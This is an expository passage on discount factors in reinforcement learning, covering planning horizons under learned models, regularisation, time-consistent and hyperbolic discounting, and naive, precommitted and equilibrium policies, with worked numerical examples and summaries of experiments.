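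Discounting also assigns zero value to the end of the process, so if a broken robot blocks a road for a week, the designer has to add a separate penalty. The designer must also know the hazard, which is the chance that the process ends at each step, because a constant hazard of unknown size leads to hyperbolic discounting, in which weights fall quickly at first and then more slowly.

### Sums and updates that converge

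One of the purely mathematical reasons for discounting is that it keeps the return of an endless run finite, so a designer can compare policies whose undiscounted totals are all infinite.

Discounting also lets one calculate values by repeated updates. One starts with any estimates, puts them into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and uses the results as the next estimates. Suppose two sets of estimates differ by at most d in any state. Averaging over next states and choosing the best action can't widen this gap, and the update multiplies next-state values by γ, so the new estimates differ by at most γd. The update leaves the true values unchanged, so each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

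Cutting the error a thousandfold takes at most 66 rounds at γ = 0.9, 688 at 0.99 and about 6,900 at 0.999. These figures assume a known model. According to Rawat, methods that learn from sampled experience have slower guaranteed convergence, even with enough exploration.

The need for finite sums and fast convergence doesn't help a designer decide which rewards matter, because every γ below 1 gives finite sums and a lower γ speeds convergence whatever the task. Lowering γ to save computing time also shortens the agent's effective horizon. Discounting at every step isn't always necessary. Undiscounted totals are finite in tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, and average reward works for many continuing tasks. Pitis's results also allow some discount factors to be 1 or more, provided that their combined effect vanishes in the long run.

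### Planning with a model learned from few data

Planning with a lower discount factor can produce a better policy even when the designer cares about the distant future. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the evaluation discount factor γ_eval, which defines how good a policy is, from the planning discount factor γ, which the agent uses to find a policy.

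The agent builds a model by counting. If an action led to a certain state in three of ten trials, the agent assigns that transition a probability of 0.3. It then finds the policy that would be best if the model were exact. The *planning loss* is how far this policy falls short of the true best one, measured in the real environment at γ_eval from the starting state where the gap is largest.

For known, non-negative rewards of at most R_max, and n samples of each action in each state, Jiang and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1−δ:

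loss ≤ R_max [1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] + [2R_max/(1−γ)²] √(ln(2|S||A||Π_γ|/δ) / 2n)

The first term is the loss from planning too short-sightedly, which would remain even with a perfect model. It equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons. At γ_eval = 0.99, it falls from 99R_max for a myopic planner (γ = 0) to zero when γ is also 0.99.

The term after the plus sign bounds the loss from errors in the model, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Four times as much data halves this term, but raising γ increases it, partly because wrong probabilities affect predictions over a longer horizon. Another reason is that |Π_γ|, the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities, grows with γ. With more candidates, a bad policy is more likely to look best by chance. Jiang and colleagues proved that this number is 1 when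 γ = 0, provided each state has a single best immediate reward. It never falls as γ rises, and for ten states and two actions it normally reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

This is the same problem as *overfitting* in other kinds of machine learning, where a flexible model fits accidents in its training data. However, the number of policies may contribute little to the error. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated this number by sampling random ten-state problems. Their fitted formula gives about 20 policies at γ = 0.99. At 95% confidence, going from 1 policy to 20 raises the error term by only about a fifth, while the factor 1/(1−γ)² raises it 10,000-fold.

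### The U-shaped curves

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and γ_eval = 0.99. The agent learned each model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions, with 1,000 datasets for each amount of data. The loss fell and then rose as the planning γ increased. The γ with the lowest loss was higher when the agent had more data, but even with 50 runs it stayed below about 0.65 on average. That is an effective horizon of under three steps, compared with an evaluation horizon of 100.

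Arumugam and colleagues reproduced the U-shaped curves, but in their calculation the theoretical bound had a U shape only between about 50,000 and 900,000 samples. With fewer samples the bound was lowest at γ = 0, and with more it was lowest at γ = γ_eval. The bound explains why a trade-off exists, but it is too loose to be used for choosing γ in a real task.

The test problems probably also contribute to the very short horizons. Each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states out of ten, so the effects of a choice fade quickly. A short horizon would hurt performance more in a task with a locked door and a distant key. Jiang, Singh and Tewari found in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* that, with an accurate model, the loss from a short horizon depends on the structure of the rewards and transitions.

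Jiang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a larger task using UCT, a planner that has an accurate simulator but simulates only a limited number of futures. An intermediate planning depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Jiang and colleagues tried choosing γ in practice by cross-validation, learning a policy from part of the data and evaluating it on a model built from the rest. This came close to the best fixed γ for each amount of data. They warn that a model built from little data can make a myopic policy look better than it is.

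### Discounting as regularisation

*Regularisation* means restricting a learning method so that it doesn't fit noise. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) showed in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that a lower discount factor regularises temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each value estimate towards the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Using γ instead of the higher evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, is equivalent to keeping γ_eval and adding a penalty of (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ) times the square of each value estimate, after rescaling the rewards and the learning rate. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 gives a penalty weight of 0.05.

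In experiments on small grids, lowering the discount factor γ helped most when there was little data, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the process moved slowly between parts of the grid. An ordinary penalty on large parameters worked about as well, so a designer may get a similar benefit without changing γ.

Rathnam and colleagues found a more serious drawback. Lowering γ has the same effect on the choice of policy as mixing the learned transition probabilities with a single distribution shared by every state and action, which makes actions seem more alike in their consequences than the data suggest. This mixing is equivalent to adding imaginary observations in proportion to the real ones. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 adds 100 imaginary observations to an action with 1,000 real ones, but only one to an action with ten. A sensible method would rely more on the data where they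 are plentiful. In their experiments, adding the same number of imaginary observations for every state and action worked better than lowering γ.

The case for a lower γ also applies when an agent learns from a fixed dataset. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a similar trade-off and shows that a lower γ can act like pessimism about an uncertain model. A lower γ suits datasets that are small or cover the possible actions poorly, so the best γ should rise as data accumulate. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) extends this to agents that learn a series of related tasks, and proposes lengthening the planning horizon as experience from earlier tasks improves the model.

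### When a stable γ hides delayed harm

Rathnam and colleagues report that low or even zero discount factors for planning are common in mobile health, medicine and education, especially when data are scarce. Harm in these fields can take time to appear, and a low γ can give it almost no weight, as in the hazard fork. Suppose a treatment brings a benefit of 1 now and damage of 20 ten steps later. The agent refuses it at γ = 0.99 but accepts it at γ = 0.6, where the damage counts for only 0.12.

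More data won't correct this choice if γ stays at 0.6, because the agent would accept even with a perfect model. Raising γ before there are enough data is also risky, since the agent may act on delayed effects that are only noise. Tuning γ by its average score may not find a suitable value either, because a rare harm has little effect on the average and cross-validation can't detect a harm that is missing from the data.

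The designer can instead keep γ high and regularise in another way. Arumugam and colleagues had the agent plan as if it would sometimes act at random, and got curves much like those from lowering γ. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, expected this method to suit tasks with catastrophic outcomes, because the agent would leave a margin for mistakes. In a grid world with a cliff, the method did best when the data came from random actions, but lost that advantage with other data. The designer can also vary the horizon by state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) bases the horizon on how much model error accumulates around each state. A separate limit on harm can also help, as long as the designer doesn't discount the harm at the same low γ.

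## When a plan made today is still best tomorrow

An agent can replan at every step. If the discount factor γ is constant, the new plan matches the old one, because each step that passes multiplies the weight of every remaining reward by the same factor, 1/γ. Other ways of weighting future rewards can lead an agent to abandon its plan even when everything has gone as expected.

### A preference that reverses

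*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example with money. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. But thirty days later, offered $100 at once or $110 the next day, they take the $100.

A *hyperbolic* discount function produces this reversal. It gives a reward n days away the weight 1/(1 + κn), where a larger κ means more impatience. At κ = 0.2 the values are:

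| Days until the $100 | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.29 | 15.28 | $110 |
| 10 | 33.33 | 34.38 | $110 |
| 5 | 50.00 | 50.00 | Tie |
| 1 | 83.33 | 78.57 | $100 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 91.67 | $100 |

With a constant daily γ, the $110 is worth 1.1γ times as much as the $100, however far away the two dates are. A person will therefore always wait for the $110 if their γ is above about 0.91 and take the $100 if it is lower.

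The table follows one person from day to day. Many experiments instead ask about both pairs of dates on the same day and infer from a reversal that the person will later change plans. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows that this inference needs an extra assumption. He separates three properties:

- **Stationarity**, as in Koopmans' conditions. On any given day, delaying both payments equally doesn't change the choice.
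- **Time invariance.** Only the delay from today matters, so the person answers "now or in a week?" the same way on every date.
- **Time consistency.** The person ranks two dated payments the same way whatever the day of asking.

Any two of these imply the third. A same-day reversal violates stationarity, but it implies inconsistency only if the person is also time-invariant.

Halevy tested time consistency in 117 economics students, who chose between a payment of $10 or $100 and one a week later that ranged from 1% less to 10% more. They chose once for payments starting immediately and once for payments starting in four weeks, then chose again four weeks later. More than half were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students also had stationary preferences, so comparing only choices made on the same day would have missed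 their inconsistency. Someone testing an artificial agent likewise has to compare its earlier plan with its later action.

### The definition and the theorem

Let d(k, t) be the weight the agent gives at step k to a reward at step t. Lattimore and Hutter call the weights *time-consistent* if, in every environment and after every history, the best next action is the same whether the agent uses its current weights or those from any earlier step.

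Because the definition covers every environment, an agent with inconsistent weights may still behave well in a particular task. A consistent agent can also react to news, since a policy already specifies an action for each history. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) describes a blackbird that can watch only one bush at a time. It starts at a blackberry bush, which offers the larger meal and might ripen early. If the berries stay unripe, an early meal becomes less likely, and the bird eventually moves to a raspberry bush. The switch is consistent because the bird could have planned it from the start.

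Lattimore and Hutter proved that weights are time-consistent exactly when, for each step k, there is a positive number α_k such that

d(k, t) = α_k d(1, t) for every t ≥ k.

In other words, the weights at each later step are a rescaled copy of the first ones. One direction of the proof follows because multiplying all the weights by α_k multiplies every plan's return by α_k, which leaves the order of the plans unchanged.

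For the other direction, suppose the relative weight of two dates changes between step 1 and step k. Then some choice between a reward on one date and a reward on the other will make the agent change its mind. In the hyperbolic example, a dollar on day 31 is worth 97% of a dollar on day 30 when seen from day 0, but only 83% when seen from day 30. If the agent can have $100 on day 30 or a larger payment on day 31, any larger payment between $102.86 and $120 causes a reversal. Ruling out all such reversals requires the relative weight of every pair of dates to stay fixed, which means that all the weights change by the same factor.

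Economists had found a similar result earlier. According to Halevy's *Diminishing Impatience* (2005), Burness showed in 1976 that when the weight may depend on both the planning date and the consumption date, consistency requires the weight to be a function of the planning date multiplied by a function of the consumption date.

Strotz's result follows from the theorem. Suppose the weight depends only on the delay n, and call it w(n). After one step, a reward that was n steps away is n − 1 steps away, so its weight changes from w(n) to w(n − 1). Consistency requires w(n − 1) = αw(n), with the same α for every n. Each weight is then 1/α times the one before it, and writing γ for 1/α gives

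w(n) = w(0)γⁿ.

Exponential discounting is therefore the only consistent kind that depends on delay alone. Weights that depend on the date can take other forms.

| Type of discounting | Weight at step k of a reward at step t | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Constant γ | γ^(t−k) | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime of m steps | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Power | 1/t^β | Yes |
| Rolling window of H steps | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | No |
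| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No |

A designer who wants γ to change over time can keep plans consistent by attaching a factor to each transition, such as 0.9 between steps 1 and 2 and 0.5 between steps 2 and 3. A reward's weight is the product of the factors between now and when the reward arrives, so each passing step divides every remaining weight by the same factor. Pitis's variable discount factors work the same way.

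An agent that applies the current step's discount factor γ to its whole future, as in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, can abandon its earlier plan when γ changes. Suppose γ is 0.9 at step 1 and 0.5 at step 2, and the agent can have 10 points at step 2 or 15 at step 3. At step 1 these are worth 9 and 12.15, so it plans to wait. At step 2 they are worth 10 and 7.5, so it takes the 10 points.

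### A fixed lifetime and a rolling window

An agent with a fixed lifetime uses the same weights at every step, so α_k is always 1. The can-collecting robot stops recharging on the last step of its shift, but it planned to do so from the start. The drawback, as Lattimore and Hutter point out, is that the designer has to know the agent's lifetime in advance.

With a rolling window, each step adds a new date, whose weight jumps from 0 to 1. Rescaling the old weights cannot produce this change, because any multiple of 0 is still 0. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives its agents a fixed lifetime for this reason, and describes time inconsistency as a planning error in which the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

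Lattimore and Hutter show how much reward an agent can lose through this error. At each step t, their agent can either wait or collect a reward of t/(t + 1) (½, ⅔, ¾ and so on), after which it earns nothing more. The agent gives full weight to the current step and the next, and ignores all later steps.

At step 1 the agent compares ½ now with ⅔ at step 2, so it plans to wait one step and then collect. At step 2 it can now see the ¾ available at step 3, so it waits again. The same thing happens at every step, so it never collects anything.

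| Step | Collect now | Collect next step, two-step window | Collect next step, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.720 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.750 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 waits twice and collects 0.75 at step 3, as it planned from the start. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps collects 0.91 on the last step. Lengthening the rolling window doesn't help, because the best reward in the window is always at the far end. An agent with a one-step window does better than one with a longer rolling window, since it takes ½ immediately.

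Rolling windows are nevertheless common. Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter note that these programs rarely seem to be seriously inconsistent, and suggest that few games have rewards that keep growing in this way. The programs also usually estimate the value of the positions at the edge of their search, whereas the agent in the example gives those positions no value.

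### When slight inconsistency does little harm

Discounting in a real program is rarely perfectly consistent, if only because computers round numbers. Lattimore and Hutter therefore worked out how much an agent can lose when its weights are nearly consistent. They measure the loss as *regret*, which is the return of the plan that is best at step 1 minus the return the agent gets by replanning, with both returns using the weights from step 1.

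Let D(j, k) be the total difference between the weights used at steps j and k, added up over all dates from the later of the two steps onwards. If every reward is between 0 and 1, then

regret ≤ ε + D(1, T) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T − 1, T).

Here ε is a small allowance chosen in advance, and T is the first step at which the reward remaining under the original plan is at most ε. If the weights barely change from step to step, the differences are small and so is the regret.

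The bound also shows when it is safe to cut off a long calculation. If an agent discounts at γ = 0.9 but ignores everything beyond a rolling window of H steps, the bound is 2γᴴ(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ). With a ten-step window, it allows a regret of 4.5 out of a possible return of 6.5. With 50 steps it allows about 0.1, and with 100 steps about 0.0005. A window several times the effective horizon, which is ten steps here, therefore makes the inconsistency almost harmless.

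However, the theorem limits only the absolute loss, so the relative loss can still be large if all the weights are small. Lattimore and Hutter construct an example in which the agent ignores the present step and gives every later step, up to a final date, the same tiny weight δ. At any time it can settle for a steady reward of slightly less than 1 per step, and this reward increases slightly the longer it waits. Because the agent gives no weight to the present step, it always seems to lose nothing by waiting. In a task of about 100 steps, it settles only at the end and collects one reward instead of about a hundred. Its weights differ by only δ from one step to the next, yet it loses about 99% of its original plan's value.

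### Hyperbolic discounting from an unknown hazard

Hyperbolic discounting can also come from reasoning correctly about risk. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) presents Peter Sozou's 1998 derivation, in which the agent values rewards equally whenever they arrive but may not survive to collect them.

1. A known constant hazard rate λ gives ordinary discounting with γ = e^(−λ), so the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt).
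2. If the agent doesn't know λ, it can assign probabilities to the possible values. Sozou uses the density (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ), which has mean κ and makes low hazards more likely than high ones.
3. The overall chance of surviving t steps is the average of e^(−λt) over the possible hazards:

∫₀^∞ (1/κ) e^(−λ/κ) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/κ) / (1/κ + t) = 1/(1 + κt).

At κ = 0.05, the agent has a 50% chance of surviving 20 steps and a 17% chance of surviving 100. With a known hazard rate of 0.05, the chances would be 37% and 0.7%. Uncertainty makes long survival more likely because the hazard may turn out to be low. Other beliefs about the hazard give other discount functions. For example, if every value from 0 to κ is equally likely, the weight is (1 − e^(−κt))/(κt).

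The derivation shows that hyperbolic weights are an average of exponential ones. Fedus and colleagues used this to build a hyperbolic agent that learns values for many discount factors at once and averages them. They first tested the method in Pathworld, a small environment where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end, and the hazard varies between episodes and is hidden from the agent. The averaged values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ they tried. But the agent makes only one decision per episode, so Pathworld can't show whether it would keep to a plan.

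They also tested the method on 19 Atari games, where it improved on a strong standard agent in 14. An agent that learned values for the same set of discount factors but used only one factor's values to choose actions did nearly as well. The improvement therefore came mostly from learning over several horizons, and choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting added little.

### Restarting the clock

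When an agent doesn't know its hazard, surviving is evidence that the hazard is low. Let s(t) be the agent's original estimate of its chance of surviving to step t. Once it has reached step n, Bayes' rule gives s(t)/s(n) as its chance of reaching t. Every remaining weight has grown by the same factor, 1/s(n), so Lattimore and Hutter's condition holds and the agent keeps to its plan. Halevy proved in 2005 that the agent keeps to its plan under any pattern of hazard, provided that its own preference for earlier rewards, if it has one, is exponential.

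After surviving n steps, the hyperbolic agent gives a reward m steps ahead the weight 1/(1 + κ′m), where κ′ = κ/(1 + κn). It still discounts hyperbolically, but κ′ falls the longer it survives.

Suppose someone discounts the $100 and $110 payments only because the payer might disappear, with κ = 0.2 per day. On day 0, this person prefers to wait for the $110. If the payer is still there on day 30, κ′ has fallen to about 0.029, so $110 tomorrow is worth $106.94 and the person waits, as planned. Someone who still uses κ = 0.2 on day 30 values the $110 at $91.67 and takes the $100, because they haven't updated κ for the month the payer has lasted.

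The agent thus becomes inconsistent when it resets time to zero at each step and ignores the evidence from having survived so far. In the terms of Halevy's later paper, hyperbolic preferences violate stationarity, so they can be consistent only if time invariance fails as well. Survival raises the weights of both payments by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged, so Dasgupta and Maskin go too far when they argue that survival should make the agent even more determined to keep its plan.

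A designer can easily restart the discounting delay by accident. The Atari agent that Fedus and colleagues built calculates hyperbolic values from a delay of zero in every state, however long it has already survived. Restarting the delay is wrong whether the hazard is fixed for the episode or redrawn at every step. If it is fixed but hidden, the agent should track the time since the start and lower κ as that time grows. If it is redrawn, the average chance of surviving a step is 1/(1 + κ), so a constant γ of that size is correct (about 0.952 at κ = 0.05).

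### Simulated procrastination

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) looked for these effects in simulations. AIμ is a theoretical agent that chooses the policy with the highest expected return. It knows the exact probabilities of its environment, so its mistakes can't come from a wrong model of the world. The simulated version approximates AIμ by sampling possible futures seven or ten steps ahead.

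At each step the agent could take 4 points immediately or work towards 1,000 points, which arrived only after six consecutive steps of work. Each run lasted 200 steps. The experimenters called an action inconsistent if it differed from the plan made one step earlier, so they could have missed slower changes of plan.

| Discounting | Behaviour | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
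| Constant γ, 0.4 or lower | Takes 4 points every time | 792 | 0 |
| Constant γ, 0.6 or higher | Always works towards the 1,000 | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, at one value of κ | Always plans to start work on the next step | 792 | 200 |
| Power, β = 1.01 | Takes 4 points for about 100 steps, then gradually switches to working | 15,412 | 0 |

At γ = 0.5 the agent wavered between the two policies, which Lamont and colleagues attribute to errors in the search. The hyperbolic agent procrastinated at only one of the eleven values of κ they tried. At the other ten, it either always took the 4 points or always worked. The power agent changed its behaviour completely without any detected change of plan. Its weights depend on its age, and it becomes more patient as it gets older.

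The exact settings at which behaviour changed are less reliable. Under the published formulas, the hyperbolic and power agents should both have worked towards the 1,000 points from the first step, so the approximate search or an unreported setting probably affected the results.

The formula does predict endless delay if the large reward is 200 points and κ is 1.8. Counting rewards only up to the first 200 points, starting work now is worth 200/10 = 20. Taking 4 points first and starting on the next step is worth 4 + 200/11.8 = 20.9, and putting the work off for two steps is worth 20.1. The agent therefore plans to start on the next step. When that step comes, the agent again measures delays from the present, so the numbers are the same and it takes another 4 points. It keeps earning 4 points per step, although working would earn an average of 33.

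## Acting on preferences that change with time

An agent with inconsistent discounting can find that its original plan no longer looks best. Under a naive policy, it does whatever looks best now. Under a precommitted policy, it sticks to the original plan. Under an equilibrium policy, it chooses only plans that its later selves will want to carry out. These policies can lead to three different outcomes in the same problem.

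### One harvest, three answers

Suppose a farm robot can harvest a field once, at step 1, 2 or 3. The field yields 7 crates at step 1, 13 at step 2 or 24 at step 3. The robot discounts hyperbolically with κ = 1, so it weights a crate by 1 if harvested now, 1/2 if harvested one step later and 1/3 if harvested two steps later. It always measures these delays from the current step.

| Harvest at | Crates | Value seen from step 1 | Value seen from step 2 | Policy that harvests then |
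|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 7 | 7.0 | – | Equilibrium |
| Step 2 | 13 | 6.5 | 13.0 | Naive |
| Step 3 | 24 | 8.0 | 12.0 | Precommitted |

The naive robot waits at step 1 because it plans to harvest at step 3. At step 2 it replans, finds that 13 crates now are worth more than 24 crates at step 3, which it discounts to 12, and harvests. It gets the outcome it ranked last at step 1. The precommitted robot makes the same plan and keeps to it, even though harvesting immediately looks better at step 2.

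The equilibrium robot treats its self at each step as a separate player and works backwards. Its step-2 self will harvest, since 13 is more than 12. Waiting at step 1 therefore leads to a harvest worth 6.5 to the step-1 self, so it takes the 7 crates immediately. No self can gain by changing only its own action.

With a constant γ, all three policies would harvest at the same step.

### Which policy is rational

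Under the naive policy, the agent always acts on its current ranking and doesn't have to forecast its own behaviour. But it wrongly assumes that it will follow its current plan. The robot passes up 7 crates because it expects to wait for 24, though it could have worked out that it wouldn't wait. When the same choice keeps coming back, the agent can put off a large reward forever, as Lamont and colleagues' hyperbolic agent did.

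The precommitted policy has the highest value under the step-1 weights. If those weights are the designer's real objective, abandoning the plan is a mistake. The main objection is that there may be no reason to favor the step-1 weights over later ones. If the designer had switched the robot on at step 2, in the same field with the same crop, it would have committed to harvesting at once.

The equilibrium policy needs no enforcement, because each self prefers to do its part, but it can still leave every self worse off than a precommitted plan would. The step-1 robot values the precommitted plan, harvesting at step 3, at 8, compared with 7 for the equilibrium. The later selves count only rewards still to come, so they would get 12 and 24 under the plan instead of nothing. The three selves can't reach this plan by choosing separately.

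The ranking also depends on how the policies are scored. The equilibrium policy scores 7 under the step-1 weights and the naive policy scores 6.5. But a farmer who counts crates without weighting them would prefer the naive policy, which yields 13 crates rather than 7.

Which preferences the agent should act on can depend on where the discount weights come from. If the robot discounts only because of an unknown hazard, it will keep to its first plan as long as it updates its estimate of the hazard after surviving. If the weights describe what a person cares about at each moment, there may be no neutral way to rank the person's earlier and later preferences, and the designer has to decide which ones the agent should follow.

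### Paying to bind a later self

Suppose someone offers at step 1 to lock the harvester until step 3. A robot that foresees its own behaviour expects a value of 8 with the lock and 7 without it, so it would give up as much as one crate for the lock. The naive robot would give up nothing because it expects to wait anyway, even though it would gain more, with its actual result rising from 6.5 to 8. A robot with a constant γ gains nothing from the lock, because its later selves will follow the plan.

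The lock must also hold at step 2, when the robot would give up as much as one crate to open it. A fine of more than one crate for harvesting at step 2 would work just as well, because it makes waiting the better choice, so the robot never incurs it.

Binding can do harm when circumstances change. For example, a locked harvester stays locked even if hail is on its way at step 2. A precommitted policy can avoid this problem because it is a rule for every history, so it can include "harvest early if hail is forecast". The designer of an artificial agent may not need a lock or a fine, because they can program the agent to keep using the weights from step 1.

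### Adding elapsed time to the state

To learn a precommitted policy, an agent needs to know how much time has passed since the start. Let d(t) be the weight that the starting self gives to a reward after t steps. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, use a Bellman equation in which the discount factor depends on t:

Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + [d(t+1)/d(t)] E[max over a′ of Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)]

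Here Q_t(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s after t steps and acting optimally from then on. The ratio in square brackets is the discount for the next step alone. For the harvest robot, it is 1/2 for the first step and (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 for the second. Waiting is worth 24 × 2/3 = 16 at step 2, which is more than 13, and 16 × 1/2 = 8 at step 1, which is more than 7. The robot now waits until step 3, even without a lock.

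Elapsed time has to be part of the state because the best action in the same situation can change over time, and a policy that depends only on the situation can't account for that. Suppose an agent with κ = 1 can take 10 points now or 14 on the next step. At the start, the ratio between successive discount factors is 1/2, so the 14 points are worth 7 and the agent should take the 10. After two steps the ratio has risen to 3/4, so the 14 points are worth 10.5 and the agent should wait.

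This method gives the agent more to learn, since each situation may need a different response at each time. Also, with hyperbolic weights the ratio approaches 1 as time passes, so in an endless task the Bellman update no longer reduces errors by a fixed proportion. Moghimi and colleagues' exact method therefore assumes a known final step. For endless tasks, they suggest capping the ratio below 1.

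### Learning many discount factors at once

The hyperbolic agent built by Fedus and colleagues has no such clock. The weights for its average over discount factors come from this formula:

1/(1 + κt) = ∫₀¹ (1/κ) γ^(1/κ − 1) γᵗ dγ

At κ = 1 this is the plain average of γᵗ over all values of γ from 0 to 1, which gives the harvest robot's weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The agent approximates the integral with a limited set of discount factors. One neural network processes the game screen, and each discount factor needs only its own small output layer. The largest factor stays below 1 because learning becomes unstable as the factor approaches 1.

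The averaged values were the most accurate in Pathworld, but an agent with γ = 0.975 also chose the best path. The gain in accuracy depended on assuming the right distribution for the hazard. When the experimenters drew the hazard from a uniform distribution instead of the assumed exponential one, the averaged values had a mean squared error of 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

Fedus and colleagues credit the agent's gains in 14 of 19 Atari games mainly to the extra predictions, which seem to help the network learn useful features. Adding these predictions to C51, a simpler agent, improved its scores in nine of ten games. But combining them with prioritised replay, in which the agent learns more often from past experiences that it predicted badly, hurt performance in four of ten games.

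### A time-consistent agent on Atari

Moghimi and colleagues keep the set of discount factors but change how the agent combines them. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight on each factor by the factor itself, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If it starts with equal weights on γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, then after ten steps 0.9 has 99.7% of the weight. The agent therefore becomes more patient as a run goes on, exactly as its starting weights require.

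The experimenters trained this agent on 50 Atari games, with three runs per game, and compared it with four other agents. All the hyperbolic agents used κ = 0.05 and ten discount factors. Training lasted 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, and they left out five especially hard games.

| Baseline | Time step as input | Games in which the time-consistent agent did better | Median improvement |
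|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, in the style of Fedus and colleagues | No | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| The same agent with a clock | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Single γ = 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |
| Ten discount factors, acting on the largest | No | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |

The second row is the fairest test of time consistency, because both agents see the time step and differ only in whether the weights change with it. Keeping the weights fixed helped there, but less than half as much as in the first row. If each game were a coin flip, a split at least as uneven as 33 to 17 would still happen about 3% of the time.

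The last two rows can't show that hyperbolic discounting is better than a constant γ, because their baselines had no clock. A clock alone can help in a game where the right move depends on how long the game has lasted. Patience may also explain the result in the second row. The scores are game returns, which may favour patient play, and the time-consistent agent gets more patient with every step while the baseline does not. Testing an agent that has a clock and always acts on the largest discount factor would help separate the two effects.

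Moghimi and colleagues also trained an investor that could buy one goal halfway through a run and another at the end. The later goal cost 1.5 times as much and was worth twice as much. In 30-period runs, the investor bought the early goal 44% of the time with hyperbolic weights (κ = 0.05), 28% with γ = 0.99 and 23% without discounting. Moghimi and colleagues describe this as a preference reversal that exponential discounting can't capture. But the rewards arrive on only two dates, so the best policy for maximising expected reward depends only on the relative weight of those dates. A constant γ of about 0.976 would give the same relative weight and therefore the same best policy. The experiment shows only that the hyperbolic investor is less patient than the other two.

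### Finding an equilibrium in an endless task

Working backwards finds the equilibrium of the harvest problem because that problem has a last step. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, study tasks without one. They follow Strotz in treating the decision as a game among the agent's successive selves. A policy is an equilibrium if no self, at any time and in any state, can gain by changing its own action while the later selves follow the policy. In their model, the value of a reward may depend on when and where the agent evaluates it, so the results also cover inconsistency that doesn't come from discounting.

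Even with finitely many states, there may be no equilibrium in which every self chooses a definite action. Cao and Wang therefore let each self randomize its action, and they add a bonus of λ times the *entropy* of the action probabilities, a measure of how evenly spread the probabilities are. Each self then has exactly one best response to the later selves: to choose action a with a probability density proportional to exp(H(a)/λ). H(a) is the immediate reward plus the expected value of everything that follows, using the present self's weights. As λ gets smaller, the choice concentrates more on the actions with the highest H(a).

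They prove that an equilibrium exists for every positive λ, provided that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the action and don't grow too fast. They then prove that, as λ shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges to a randomised equilibrium of the original problem. The proofs cover infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, but they don't show that the equilibrium is good for the agent, and the harvest problem suggests it may not be.

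Cao and Wang compute an equilibrium by *policy iteration*. The program starts with a guess at the values, finds each self's best response, works out the values of the resulting policy, and repeats. In an ordinary MDP, each round produces a policy at least as good as the last. That guarantee fails here because a change that one self prefers may be worse for another. They prove that if discounting is strong enough, the method still converges exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium. A smaller λ brings the result closer to an equilibrium of the original problem, but the proof then requires stronger discounting.

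In their counterexample with weak discounting, an agent is stuck in a costly state. At each step it chooses a probability a of leaving for good and incurs a cost of 2 + 4a, which is 2 if it is certain to stay and 6 if it is certain to leave. A cost k steps away has weight ½(0.99ᵏ + 0.01ᵏ). This weight falls by half over the first step, about 2% over the second, and about 1% over each later step.

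- If the next self is going to leave, its cost counts for 6 × ½ = 3. Staying now costs 2 + 3 = 5 in total, which is less than 6, so the present self stays.
- If the later selves will hardly ever leave, their costs count for far more than the extra 4 that it takes to get out, so the present self leaves.

At λ = 0.01, policy iteration alternates between these two answers forever, and its value for the later costs switches between about 3 and 51. The equilibrium that uses the same policy at every step lies between the two answers, and in it the agent leaves with a probability of about 0.48 per step.

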